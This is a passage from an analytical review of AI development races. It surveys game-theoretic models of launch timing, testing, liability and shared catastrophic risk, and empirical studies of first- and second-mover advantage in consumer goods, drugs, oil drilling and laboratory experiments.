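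Some safety work serves both groups. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that safety investment is hard to separate from improvements in product quality. It concludes that fierce competition should lead firms to invest a good deal in preventing many types of accident, but finds signs that leading firms neglect catastrophic risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

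Even a little safety work that buyers won't pay for can remove the follower's advantage. In the 1995 example with tastes from 0 to 1, suppose whichever firm follows spends part of its extra development time on such work. This shrinks its quality lead. Because the follower's advantage was already small, both firms rush if the work takes more than about 3.3 percent of that time, or twelve days a year.

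The nearest precedent outside AI is a model of green products. *Switching to Green* (Galasso and Tombak, 2014) studies when firms adopt a product technology that includes a public good, meaning a benefit that people receive whether or not they pay for it. It examines how adoption dates depend on competition, product differentiation, differences between firms and how much a firm itself gains from contributing to the public good. It also considers consumer subsidies, which make buyers act as if they valued the public benefit, so the firm can earn money from it as it would from ordinary quality.

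Releasing a green product late only delays its benefits, but releasing an AI product early may cause harm, and the developer may not know beforehand whether it will.

### Launching now or testing first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two identical firms, each with a finished AI product that is unsafe with probability $u$. A firm can launch in the first of two periods, or use that period to test its product and decide in the second whether to launch.

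A firm that sells a safe product alone earns 1 per period. An unsafe product causes an accident in the period it launches, and the firm pays a liability $H$. The firm can then withdraw the product and do no further harm. When both firms sell, they split the market, and each receives half the profit or pays half the liability.

Testing never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only with probability $\beta$. A launch reveals for certain whether a product is safe. The rival also learns about its own product from the launch, because the two products may share the same flaws. Choi and colleagues describe this with a correlation $\kappa$, which is 0 if the risks are independent and 1 if the products are either both safe or both unsafe. They justify the correlation by noting that many AI systems derive from a few underlying models.

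Finally, the early firm has a market advantage. If only one firm launches in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps a market share of $s > 1/2$ when the other firm arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this to user data, switching costs and the use of a better model to build the next one. A share near 1 would resemble permanent lock-in.

Let $P_2$ be the probability that both products are safe, $P_1$ the probability that only the firm's own product is safe, and $P_0$ the probability that neither is:

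$$P_2=(1-u)^2+\kappa u(1-u),\quad P_1=(1-\kappa)u(1-u),\quad P_0=u^2+\kappa u(1-u).$$

If the two periods count equally, a firm's expected profits are as follows, with its own choice written first:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi(\text{now, now})&=P_2+\tfrac32P_1-\tfrac12uH\\
\pi(\text{now, wait})&=(1+s)P_2+\big[1+\beta+(1-\beta)s\big]P_1-uH\\
\pi(\text{wait, now})&=(1-s)\big[P_2-(1-\beta)HP_1\big]+J\big[P_1-(1-\beta)HP_0\big]\\
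\pi(\text{wait, wait})&=\tfrac12P_2+\big[\beta+\tfrac12(1-\beta)(1-H)\big]P_1-\tfrac12(1-\beta^2)HP_0
\end{aligned}$$

$J$ is 1 if a firm whose own test found nothing would still launch after its rival's product failed, and 0 if it would not. The firm launches only if it thinks the probability that its product is unsafe is below $1/(1+H)$.

For example, let $u$ be 56 percent, $\beta$ 60 percent, $\kappa$ one half and $H$ 1, so a firm launches only if the risk is below 50 percent. A clean test lowers the estimated risk from 56 to 34 percent. If the rival has launched a safe product, the estimate falls further, to 13 percent, but if the rival's product has failed, the estimate rises to 59 percent and the firm stays out.

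Each firm compares launching now with waiting, given what it expects its rival to do:

- Both launch now if $\pi(\text{now, now})>\pi(\text{wait, now})$.
- Only one launches now if $\pi(\text{now, wait})>\pi(\text{wait, wait})$ and $\pi(\text{wait, now})>\pi(\text{now, now})$.
- Both wait if $\pi(\text{wait, wait})>\pi(\text{now, wait})$.

The interesting cases are those in which an untested launch loses money in its first period, meaning $(1-u)-uH$ is negative. Otherwise both firms launch immediately, as they would if they cooperated. Choi and colleagues also assume that the test is informative enough that, if both firms wait, each will launch whenever its own test finds nothing.

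### A numerical case

Let $u=0.55$, $H=1$ and $s=0.9$, and suppose that testing detects every unsafe product. An untested launch then loses 0.10 on average in the first period, and it teaches the firms nothing that testing would not. Together they earn most by waiting. The expected profits are:

| | Fully correlated risks | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both launch now, each firm | 0.175 | 0.299 |
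| One launches now, the early firm | 0.305 | 0.330 |
| One launches now, the waiting firm | 0.045 | 0.268 |
| Both test first, each firm | 0.225 | 0.349 |

When risks are fully correlated, a firm earns more by launching now, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore launch, and each earns 0.175 instead of 0.225. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

When risks are independent, each firm prefers to wait if its rival waits and to launch if its rival launches. Both firms waiting and both firms launching are therefore equilibria, and the firms may end up in the worse one, where both launch, only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

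Correlation between the products' risks worsens the race because it raises the chance that both products are safe. In that case the firms compete in the second period, when the early firm's larger market share is valuable. If the risks are independent, a firm that waits is more likely to find that its rival has failed and left it the whole market. In this example, once the correlation exceeds about 0.19, launching now is the better choice whatever the rival does.

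The fear of missing out depends on a questionable assumption about liability. When both firms launch, each serves half the market and pays half as much for an accident as it would if it had launched alone. Halving the liability is reasonable for a fault that harms each customer separately, but a system that helps someone build a weapon could do the same damage with half as many users. If each firm had to pay the full liability, both would wait when risks are independent. When risks are fully correlated, only one would launch early, and it would earn 0.305 while the other earned 0.045.

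### From too early to too late

The three types of outcome appear in order as the risk rises. Choi and colleagues work them out for $H=1$ and equally important periods, assuming that firms with two possible equilibria choose the one that is better for both. For an early market share of 90 percent, the ranges are:

| Probability that a product is unsafe | How competition can distort the launch |
|---|---|
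| 50 to 64 percent | Both firms may launch when they would earn more by both waiting. |
| 64 to 73 percent | Too few firms may launch early, because each hopes to learn from the other. |
| Above 73 percent | Both firms wait, as they would if they cooperated. |

Whether a distortion occurs within the first two ranges also depends on the correlation and the accuracy of testing. The boundary between these two ranges is lower when the early market share is smaller, falling to 55 percent when the share is 60 percent.

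In the middle range, the firm that waits can have a second-mover advantage. Suppose the risks are fully correlated, the products have a 56 percent chance of being unsafe, the early firm keeps 60 percent of the market, and testing catches 60 percent of unsafe products. If one firm launches and the other waits, the early firm earns 0.144 and the waiting firm earns 0.176. Neither gains by switching, because the early firm would earn only 0.041 if it waited too, and the waiting firm would earn 0.160 if it launched too.

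The waiting firm earns 22 percent more although its product is no better. If the early product is safe, the waiting firm enters with 40 percent of the market and no risk. If it is unsafe, the waiting firm stays out and pays nothing. Unlike the follower in the 1995 model, which gains from higher quality, the waiting firm gains from learning whether the early product is safe. This advantage therefore doesn't depend on buyers valuing safety, but it does require that the early firm pay for its accidents and that the accidents leave the market intact.

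This advantage also depends on poor testing. If testing caught 90 percent of unsafe products in the same market, neither firm would launch early, because a test would be a cheaper way to learn. Between about 85 and 89 percent, neither launches early, although their joint profits would be higher if one did. For society, however, it is best that neither launches early if an accident does enough damage and the two periods count equally.

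### Changing the firms' incentives

Choi and colleagues propose correcting liability first. A firm ignores harm to others beyond its own liability and benefit to consumers beyond its own profit. To balance the two, its liability should equal total damage divided by one plus the consumer benefit per dollar of profit. If consumers gain three dollars for each dollar of profit, the firm should pay a quarter of the damage.

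This makes the firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm can still gain by launching before the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also favour policies that reduce the early firm's advantage or make AI systems less alike, such as support for academic research and openly available models. In the numerical case with fully correlated risks, the early firm's market share would have to fall from 90 percent to below 61 percent to rule out a race. Raising liability by about 47 percent would also rule it out.

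More accurate testing makes waiting more profitable for the two firms together, but it doesn't always make waiting the better choice for each firm. When fear of missing out drives the race, Choi and colleagues suggest that governments may need to regulate launches directly according to their risk, as the European Union's AI Act does.

### When a disaster ends the market for everyone

The waiting firm in this model can watch its rival fail and enter afterwards. It loses that protection if the failure destroys the market. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the first launch, at quality $x$, causes such a disaster. Counting profits from the launch onwards, both curves shrink by the same factor:

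$$L(x)\ \to\ \big(1-p(x)\big)L(x),\qquad F(x)\ \to\ \big(1-p(x)\big)F(x).$$

The curves therefore still cross at the same quality. Development costs before the launch don't change this, because both firms have paid the same amount. A careful firm that lets its rival go first has no advantage if the rival's product causes a disaster, because both firms then lose their future sales.

The risk can remove the follower's advantage. In the quality model with a development cost of 0.1, the leader entered at a quality of 4.76, before the curves crossed at 5.53, and the follower earned more. Now suppose the chance of disaster is $e^{-0.3x}$, which is 24 percent at 4.76 and 19 percent at 5.53. A firm certain to lead would now wait until about 6.0, because delay makes its own launch safer. But leading becomes the better role at 5.53, so both firms rush to enter then, and each earns 0.22.

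The shared danger delays the first launch a little, from 4.76 to 5.53. No level of danger can delay it further in this market, because from 5.53 onwards each firm would rather launch than let its rival launch.

If the danger continues after the launch, the follower loses more than the leader because the follower's sales come later. In the 1995 example with tastes from 0 to 1 and a discount rate of 10 percent, the firms rush instead of waiting if, from the leader's launch onwards, the chance of a market-ending disaster exceeds about 0.35 percent a year.

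Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion with a fixed cost of catastrophe. Let a product be worth $V$ and cost $I$ to launch, and let a catastrophe cost each firm $D$, whichever of them caused it. With $u$ and $s$ as before,

$$L=(1-u)sV-uD-I,\qquad F=(1-u)(1-s)V-uD.$$

The term $uD$ appears in both payoffs, so it does not affect whether a firm prefers leading to following. With $s=0.9$, $u=0.2$, $I=10$ and $D=100$, leading is better than following if $V$ is above 15.6, but it is profitable only if $V$ is above 41.7. At $V=30$, the leader expects to lose 8.4 and the follower 17.6. A larger $D$ raises the upper threshold but not the lower one. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

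Tan's comparison assumes that the rival will launch if the firm doesn't. If neither launches, both earn zero, which is better than either loss, so two firms that trusted each other to stay out would do so. The argument therefore shows that a large shared danger can't stop a race in which each firm is sure the other will launch, but it doesn't show that such a race has to begin.

A careful firm may have more reason than its rival to go first. Suppose the winner takes the whole market, and the firm believes that its own product has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30 percent chance. By the firm's estimate, letting the rival launch first would raise the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, so the firm would rather launch first however little the product is worth. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe.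 Both firms can have this incentive if each believes that its own product is safer.

Harm that falls only on the firm that causes it has the opposite effect, because it lowers $L$ without changing $F$. This is why liability encourages waiting in Choi and colleagues' model. Tan finds that a private liability of $2D$ would eliminate the suicide region. Nobody could collect it after a catastrophe that destroyed everything, so it would work only by deterring the launch.

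### Waiting for the other firm to stop

Whether two firms can trust each other to hold back depends on what each can observe and how it expects the other to respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such a pause is hard to arrange.

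Their model is about when to stop developing, not when to launch. Two firms improve their technologies at the same speed. Each earns more when its own technology improves and less when its rival's does. A firm that stops can never restart, but it keeps selling what it has built. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, no equilibrium has firms continuing past a certain point. This is the point at which a firm would stop even if it wrongly believed that its rival's technology would never improve again. That belief makes the firm as optimistic as possible about the profit from continuing, so a realistic firm has no reason to go further. A firm at this point also knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too.

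One of their examples shows how much competition can add to the danger. For each unit of development, a firm's prize grows by 30 percent and its share of the profits rises if it gets ahead. The chance of disaster per unit of time starts at a rate of 20 percent and rises steadily. Two evenly matched firms reach the ceiling at the date $t$ when

$$0.3+0.5=0.2\,e^{0.4t}.$$

The 0.3 is the growth of the prize and the 0.5 is the gain from taking a larger share. This gives a ceiling of about 3.5, where the disaster rate is 80 percent. A firm whose rival had never started would stop at about 1.9, where the rate is 43 percent.

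If the firms stop at different dates, the one that stops later earns more because it ends up with the better technology. The less cautious firm therefore has the second-mover advantage here. A careful developer that stops first limits its own income and stays exposed to the danger until its rival stops.

When firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, each prefers to continue until it knows the other has. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the disaster takes one unit of time to arrive on average. Relative to current profit, each firm's future is worth 10 if both stop, 1.18 if both continue forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never notices. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. With faster news, both firms eventually stop. If the news is fast enough, they pass the ceiling by at most an amount roughly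 proportional to the average delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. The effect of faster news then changes direction:

| Average time until a stop becomes known | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| 3 | Willing firms may stop together at once, or both may race forever. |
| 1 | Both always race forever. |
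| 0.5 | Two willing firms no longer race forever with certainty. |

When the average delay is 1, a firm can find out fairly quickly whether its rival has stopped, so it would rather continue and check than stop at the agreed time. When the delay is 0.5, the rival responds soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. Better monitoring can therefore undermine an agreement between firms that distrust each other, unless the monitoring becomes very fast.

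In a sequel, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to pause and resume. Safety research advances at a constant speed, and the danger exists only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. Two evenly matched firms can stay safe by developing no faster than safety research does. For example, if racing together would raise each firm's profit by 20 percent a year and safety research moves at half their top speed, keeping pace with it lowers their profit growth by 10 percentage points. Both firms then gain from slowing down if racing would expose them to a constant disaster rate above 10 percent a year.

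Firms may race even when they would jointly gain from slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the danger is low and may either race or slow down when it is intermediate. When the danger is high, there is an equilibrium with slower development but none in which firms race constantly. If a firm can hide its latest technology for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes slowing down harder to sustain. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down therefore has a reason to let them see its unreleased systems.

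This result is compatible with Tan's, although the two appear to conflict. Tan compares leading with following at the moment of launch, when the firm takes its rival's launch as given. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the rival's decision depends on what the firm does, so a firm that slows down may also reduce the danger from its rival.

### When nearly everything goes to the first firm

The second-mover advantage disappears if the follower earns almost nothing. The follower's curve $F$ is then close to zero, so leading is better as soon as it yields any profit. Firms enter at that point and compete away nearly the whole prize.

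*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race of this kind, in which firms compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of arriving first. The emphasis on being first goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which models developers that sacrifice safety for speed in order to win.

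Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

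These results apply if one AI system would give its owner lasting control of the whole market, rather than to ordinary AI products, whose makers can sell alongside each other for years. A careful developer that expects one system to take the whole market can't count on earning more by entering later, even if its version would be much safer.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much of a race might come from the prize and how much from each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing developers complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to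 about 4 percent.

Removing the prize first closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between these two outcomes. Removing it after the developers take full account of the danger they create closes less of the gap, and the average share over both orders is 65 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario, then set how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the developers would race at that pace. The calculation therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether it is actually that strong.

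The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common limit. But if only one developer slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the developer gives up some of its chance of winning the prize and removes only part of the danger.

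## Evidence from past markets and laboratory races

Early research on the order of entry mostly found that first entrants had an advantage. *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* (Urban, Carter and colleagues, 1986) compared 82 brands in 24 categories of consumer products and found that later entrants had smaller market shares. It estimated that the second brand in a market gets 71 percent of the pioneer's share and the third gets 58 percent. Other studies used PIMS, a database in which companies described their own businesses, and found that pioneers had an average market share of about 29 percent.

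Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that these figures overstate pioneers' success. Both datasets covered only surviving products, so a pioneer that had failed could not lower the average. Researchers also relied on companies to report when they had entered. In PIMS, 52 percent of businesses called themselves pioneers, partly because the definition covered any business that was "one of the pioneers". Strictly speaking, a market has only one first mover, but *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a handbook chapter, notes that researchers often identify several.

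### Finding the pioneers that had vanished

Golder and Tellis identified the first company to sell each product from accounts written when the market was new. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books, preferred writers with no stake in the outcome, and looked for a second source to confirm their findings. Trommer's Red Letter, for example, went on sale 14 years before Miller Lite, which Urban and colleagues had treated as the first light beer. MITS was selling personal computers in 1975, before Apple, though many people think of Apple as the pioneer.

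The two researchers examined about 500 brands in 50 categories, but their main results exclude 14 categories, such as soap and bacon, that were too old for anyone to tell who had sold the product first. Of the remaining 36, they started with 17 fairly recent consumer products, such as microwave ovens and light beer. The results surprised them, so they added two groups that should make pioneers look better. One was 12 categories from a published list of brands that had led their markets in 1923 and mostly still did, and the other was seven categories with a widely recognized pioneer.

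A pioneer counted as a failure if sales under its original brand name had ended. The table compares pioneers with early leaders, the brands that had the largest share when the market started to grow.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still or again the market leader | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. In those newer categories, the typical pioneer led the market for only five years. Pioneers that did not survive explain about half of the difference from the older studies, since the survivors had an average market share of 19 percent.

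This comparison doesn't show that firms do better by waiting. Golder and Tellis picked the early leaders because they had succeeded, but a firm deciding whether to wait can't know if it will become a leader or one of the later entrants that fail. They report no failure rate for later entrants as a group, so they corrected survivor bias only for pioneers. They also mention a consulting firm's estimate that 33 to 35 percent of new products fail, which may be a fairer comparison. Pioneers fail more often than that, but the gap is much smaller than the sixfold one between pioneers and early leaders.

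The early leaders may also owe their success to money. Golder and Tellis credit them with spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it. In Kellogg Insight's *The Second Mover Advantage*, marketing professor Gregory Carpenter says pioneers are often poorly funded, so richer competitors enter quickly and win the markets the pioneers created. A careful AI developer with less money than its rushed rival can't expect the same result just from arriving later.

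Golder, Julie Irwin and Debanjan Mitra later studied the leading brands in 125 categories between 1921 and 2010. According to *Key Elements of Long Term Market Leadership*, a summary by the advertising research organization ARF, half of the leaders lost their position within 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and the type of product, and those that lost it almost never regained it. This seems to differ from Baron's leapfrog equilibrium, in which an overtaken firm may later retake the lead.

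### Where newer technology beats the pioneer

Pioneers do worse in some markets than in others. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra, 2002) models two opposing forces. The pioneer can take the most attractive position in a market where tastes vary, but later entrants can use newer technology, which gives them lower costs and higher quality. The paper calls this second force a vintage effect and examines how strong it has to be to overcome the pioneer's advantage.

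The researchers tested the model with data on vintage effects in 36 product categories. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where vintage effects were strong. For 12 of the categories, the researchers also measured how much buyers valued variety and quality. Pioneers did better where variety mattered more and worse where quality mattered more. This result on buyers' preferences is only suggestive because it rests on just 12 categories, which may differ in other ways that affect pioneers.

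The failure rates in Golder and Tellis support the same conclusion. Pioneers failed in 12 of 18 categories of durable goods, such as video recorders and copying machines, but in only 5 of 18 categories of nondurable goods, such as soft drinks. Golder and Tellis attribute this to faster technological change in durable goods.

Variety here means that buyers disagree about which version is best, whereas buyers in the 1995 model differed only in how much they would pay for quality. If some AI customers prefer a cautious system and others find it annoying, a developer that enters later with a more cautious system gains no quality advantage.

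Buyers' tastes may also depend on which product came first. Carpenter and Nakamoto (1989), in *Consumer Preference Formation and Pioneering Advantage*, argue that people learn what they want from a product by using the first one and judge later products against it. This could protect a pioneer even when switching costs are minimal. A late entrant would then have to change what buyers look for as well as offer a better product.

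An established firm can also introduce newer technology. Golder and Tellis note that Gillette, which was not the first to sell safety razors, kept its lead in that market by repeatedly replacing its own products.

### Two drug markets

Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, studied how a late product overtakes a pioneer. They used monthly data on 13 brands in two categories of prescription drugs sold in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from naming the drugs.

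Thirty-two physicians rated each drug on its dosage, effectiveness, side effects and range of uses, and the study used these ratings to identify the innovative brands. In each category, the second drug to arrive scored higher overall than the pioneer, and the later ones scored the same or lower. Both second entrants overtook their pioneers.

| | First category | Second category |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the innovative drug entered | 71 months | 37 months |
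| Pioneer's sales in the last month | 988,000 | 832,000 |
| Innovative drug's sales in the last month | 1,722,000 | 1,539,000 |
| Average sales of the other late drugs in the last month | 227,000 | 268,000 |

Sales here are numbers of prescriptions. In both categories, the innovative drug's repeat-prescription rate was a third higher than the pioneer's. Its growth also slowed the pioneer's growth and made the pioneer's marketing less effective, whereas the growth of the other late drugs did neither. In the second category, the innovative drug reached its larger sales on a smaller monthly marketing budget than the pioneer's.

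Physicians seldom moved a patient from one brand to another, so the innovative drug grew mostly through first prescriptions. In the earlier calculations on lock-in, the second mover could survive only if nearly all of its rival's customers were free to leave. In a growing market, a late entrant can instead win customers who haven't chosen yet. The same might be true in AI while many businesses have yet to adopt it, though less so as more of them do.

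Shankar and colleagues also estimated how long after the pioneer a better drug could arrive and still have as large a potential market. A drug that physicians rated 2 percent more innovative could arrive 38 months later, and one they rated 15 percent more innovative could arrive 118 months later. Each additional percentage point therefore allows about six more months of delay. But the same equation implies that a drug no better than the pioneer could arrive 26 months later without losing any potential market, so it probably overstates how long a firm can wait. The estimates are also unlikely to be precise, because they are based on only 13 brands.

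The two categories also come from a single industry, and Shankar and colleagues chose them because an innovative late drug had entered each one. They therefore show how a better product can overtake the first, but not how often this happens. Price also played little part, since no generic drugs entered and physicians had little reason to consider cost, whereas in the quality models much of the second entrant's profit depends on the price it can charge.

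### What market share leaves out

When a later, better product overtakes the pioneer's, their market shares don't show whether the firms rushed or waited, or which firm earned more. In the 1995 worked example, the later product outsells the first whether the firms rushed or waited. In Lambertini and Tedeschi's model, the maker of the better product can still earn less than the first entrant.

Golder and Tellis acknowledge that they measured market share, not profit. A pioneer has the market to itself for a while, so one that later failed may still have earned a good return. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a firm that earns a steady income for five years and then disappears has earned 39 percent of the present value of the same income lasting forever. The percentage would be lower for most pioneers, because sales in a new market are usually low at first, but survival data can still omit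 a large part of a pioneer's return.

A large market share doesn't guarantee a good profit either. RCA pioneered colour television sets and had the largest share of the market, but its owner, General Electric, sold the business because it wasn't profitable enough. Bell came to dominate the telephone market only after agreeing to pay a competitor 20 percent of its revenue for 17 years to settle a patent dispute.

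These histories also seldom show that the late firm chose to be late. In the timing models, both firms have the technology from the start, and one holds back to improve it. Many real latecomers may have had nothing to release when the pioneer launched. IBM sold its first personal computer six years after MITS, but the dates alone don't show whether it chose to wait, was slow to notice the market, or had only just become able to compete.

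Some companies describe waiting as their strategy. A Volkswagen executive said in 2017 that the company was "rather a second mover" in electric cars and preferred to check whether Tesla's standards were right. Golder and Tellis mention that the Japanese electronics company Matsushita generally let Sony innovate first. But Matsushita relied on its manufacturing and marketing, so it is a better example of cheap imitation than of using extra development time to build a better product.

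Even when a firm chooses its entry date, the choice depends on its strengths. Companies with strong research may enter first, while those with strong marketing may enter second. A difference in their later success could come from those strengths rather than from their timing, so an AI developer that copied the timing without having the strengths might not get the same result.

### Oil companies that wait for their neighbours

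Décaire and Wittry (2022), in *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, studied 8,725 opportunities to drill for shale oil and gas in Oklahoma and Louisiana between 2005 and 2020. A company leases a square mile of land and drills a first well. As long as that well keeps producing, the company may drill a second whenever it likes. Décaire and Wittry could observe deliberate waiting because they could see when each opportunity began and when, if ever, the company used it.

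Each company can learn about the rock nearby from a neighbour's new well, so it has a reason to let the others drill first. The more undrilled opportunities its neighbours hold, the more it can expect to learn by waiting. Décaire and Wittry found that when the number of these opportunities was one standard deviation higher, a company was 13 percent less likely to drill at any given time.

The number of neighbours could also depend on how promising the land is, so Décaire and Wittry used land records from the 1800s and early 1900s. Where the government had divided an area among many settlers, ownership tends to remain divided today. That makes it harder for one company to lease all the surrounding land, so companies there have more rivals nearby for reasons that have little to do with the oil. Companies still waited longer in those places.

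By waiting, companies chose and designed projects that were 8.3 percent more valuable, but the delay cost them about 7.4 percent of a project's value, which offset nearly all of the gain. This is roughly what one would expect from a war of attrition. Companies with a higher cost of capital waited less for their neighbours, as the theory also predicts.

Dai and colleagues cite this study as evidence for a second-mover advantage. It is good evidence that firms wait to learn from each other, but the wells don't compete for customers, so a company that drills first doesn't gain a monopoly or lock in customers. AI developers might also learn from a rival's launch, but they would have to weigh that benefit against the sales they lose while waiting. The margin in oil and gas is so thin that even a modest loss of sales would make waiting unprofitable.

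### A laboratory race with nothing for second place

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and see whether people respond as the theory predicts. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) reports such an experiment on a race to invest. Several participants watched the value of an opportunity rise and fall at random. Each knew only their own cost of investing. The first to invest received the value minus their cost, and the others received nothing from the opportunity.

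When participants competed, the first investment came at a far lower value than when a participant had no rivals. The participant with the lowest cost usually invested first. This suggests that people rush when only the first investor earns anything, and that they enter in roughly the order theory predicts for unequal rivals. But because the follower earned nothing, no participant had a reason to prefer coming second.

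### An experiment on safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as two companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

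Unsafe development also earned a player more points immediately: 2.4 if the rival chose safe development and 2 if the rival chose unsafe. Safe development earned 1 or 0.6 in the same two cases. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of ending it, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

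Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

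These rules imply the following average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a player earns more from unsafe development whatever the rival does. At the two higher risk levels, both players earn far more if both develop safely, but a player who is certain that the rival will always be unsafe still earns more by developing unsafely.

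Players can also mix safe and unsafe rounds, which makes the race harder to avoid because a single unsafe round is enough to finish ahead of a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with the 90 percent maximum risk, one unsafe round carries a 10 percent risk and raises average earnings from 59 to 99. With the 60 percent maximum, it raises them to 103.

### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: players would make more safe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players were unsafe almost equally often at 60 and 90 percent. The small difference between the rewards for a single unsafe round may partly explain this.

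They added the group with a 10 percent maximum later, after seeing that many players started with an unsafe choice and then responded to their rival. Its players chose unsafe development about a third of a standard deviation more often than players in the other two groups. One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the regression estimates and the paper's discussion both support this one. The risk to players' own earnings therefore seems to have had some effect, but a much weaker one than its size would suggest.

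The remaining findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the first results. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. A player's odds of being unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe, depending on the regression. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

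The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the regression left out the player's first choice of the race. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again. In simpler regressions that average over all these situations, being behind doesn't raise the odds of an unsafe choice.

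Players who were unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to be unsafe later. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these patterns proves cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. The regressions explain little of the variation between choices.

To test whether imitation made sense, the researchers simulated a population of players who always played safe, always played unsafe, or started with one of the two and then copied the rival's last move. Players tended to switch to strategies that earned more. When payoffs strongly influenced these switches, always playing unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10 percent, starting unsafe and then copying did best at 60 percent, and starting safe and then copying did best at 90 percent. The simulation fitted the real players best when payoffs influenced switches only weakly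 and many switches were random.

If AI developers also copy each other, both rushed releases and restraint could spread from one company to the next. The experiment was very different from a real AI market, though. More than half of the participants came from South Africa or Poland, they played short races for small sums, and a setback harmed only the player who caused it. In the models of a shared disaster, a rival's risk-taking can also harm a careful firm.

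The experiment also offers no reward for arriving later with a better product. A safe player who finishes behind keeps only the points from each round. The design therefore tests how people behave in a race but can't show whether they would settle into the maturation equilibrium.

A direct test would have to pay the first entrant for its time alone in the market and pay the second entrant more for every extra period of development. In the 1995 example, the follower earns only 3.5 percent more than the leader, so participants would have little reason to care which role they got. The market with expensive development would be easier to test, because at a development cost of $\lambda=0.5$ the follower earns three and a half times as much as the leader. An experimenter could then see whether one participant accepts the lower-paid role or both hold out for the higher-paid one.

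## Early and late releases by AI companies

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, at least two rivals had chatbots that they had chosen not to release. The launch is therefore the AI industry's closest equivalent to the first entry in a timing game.

### The chatbot launches of 2022 and 2023

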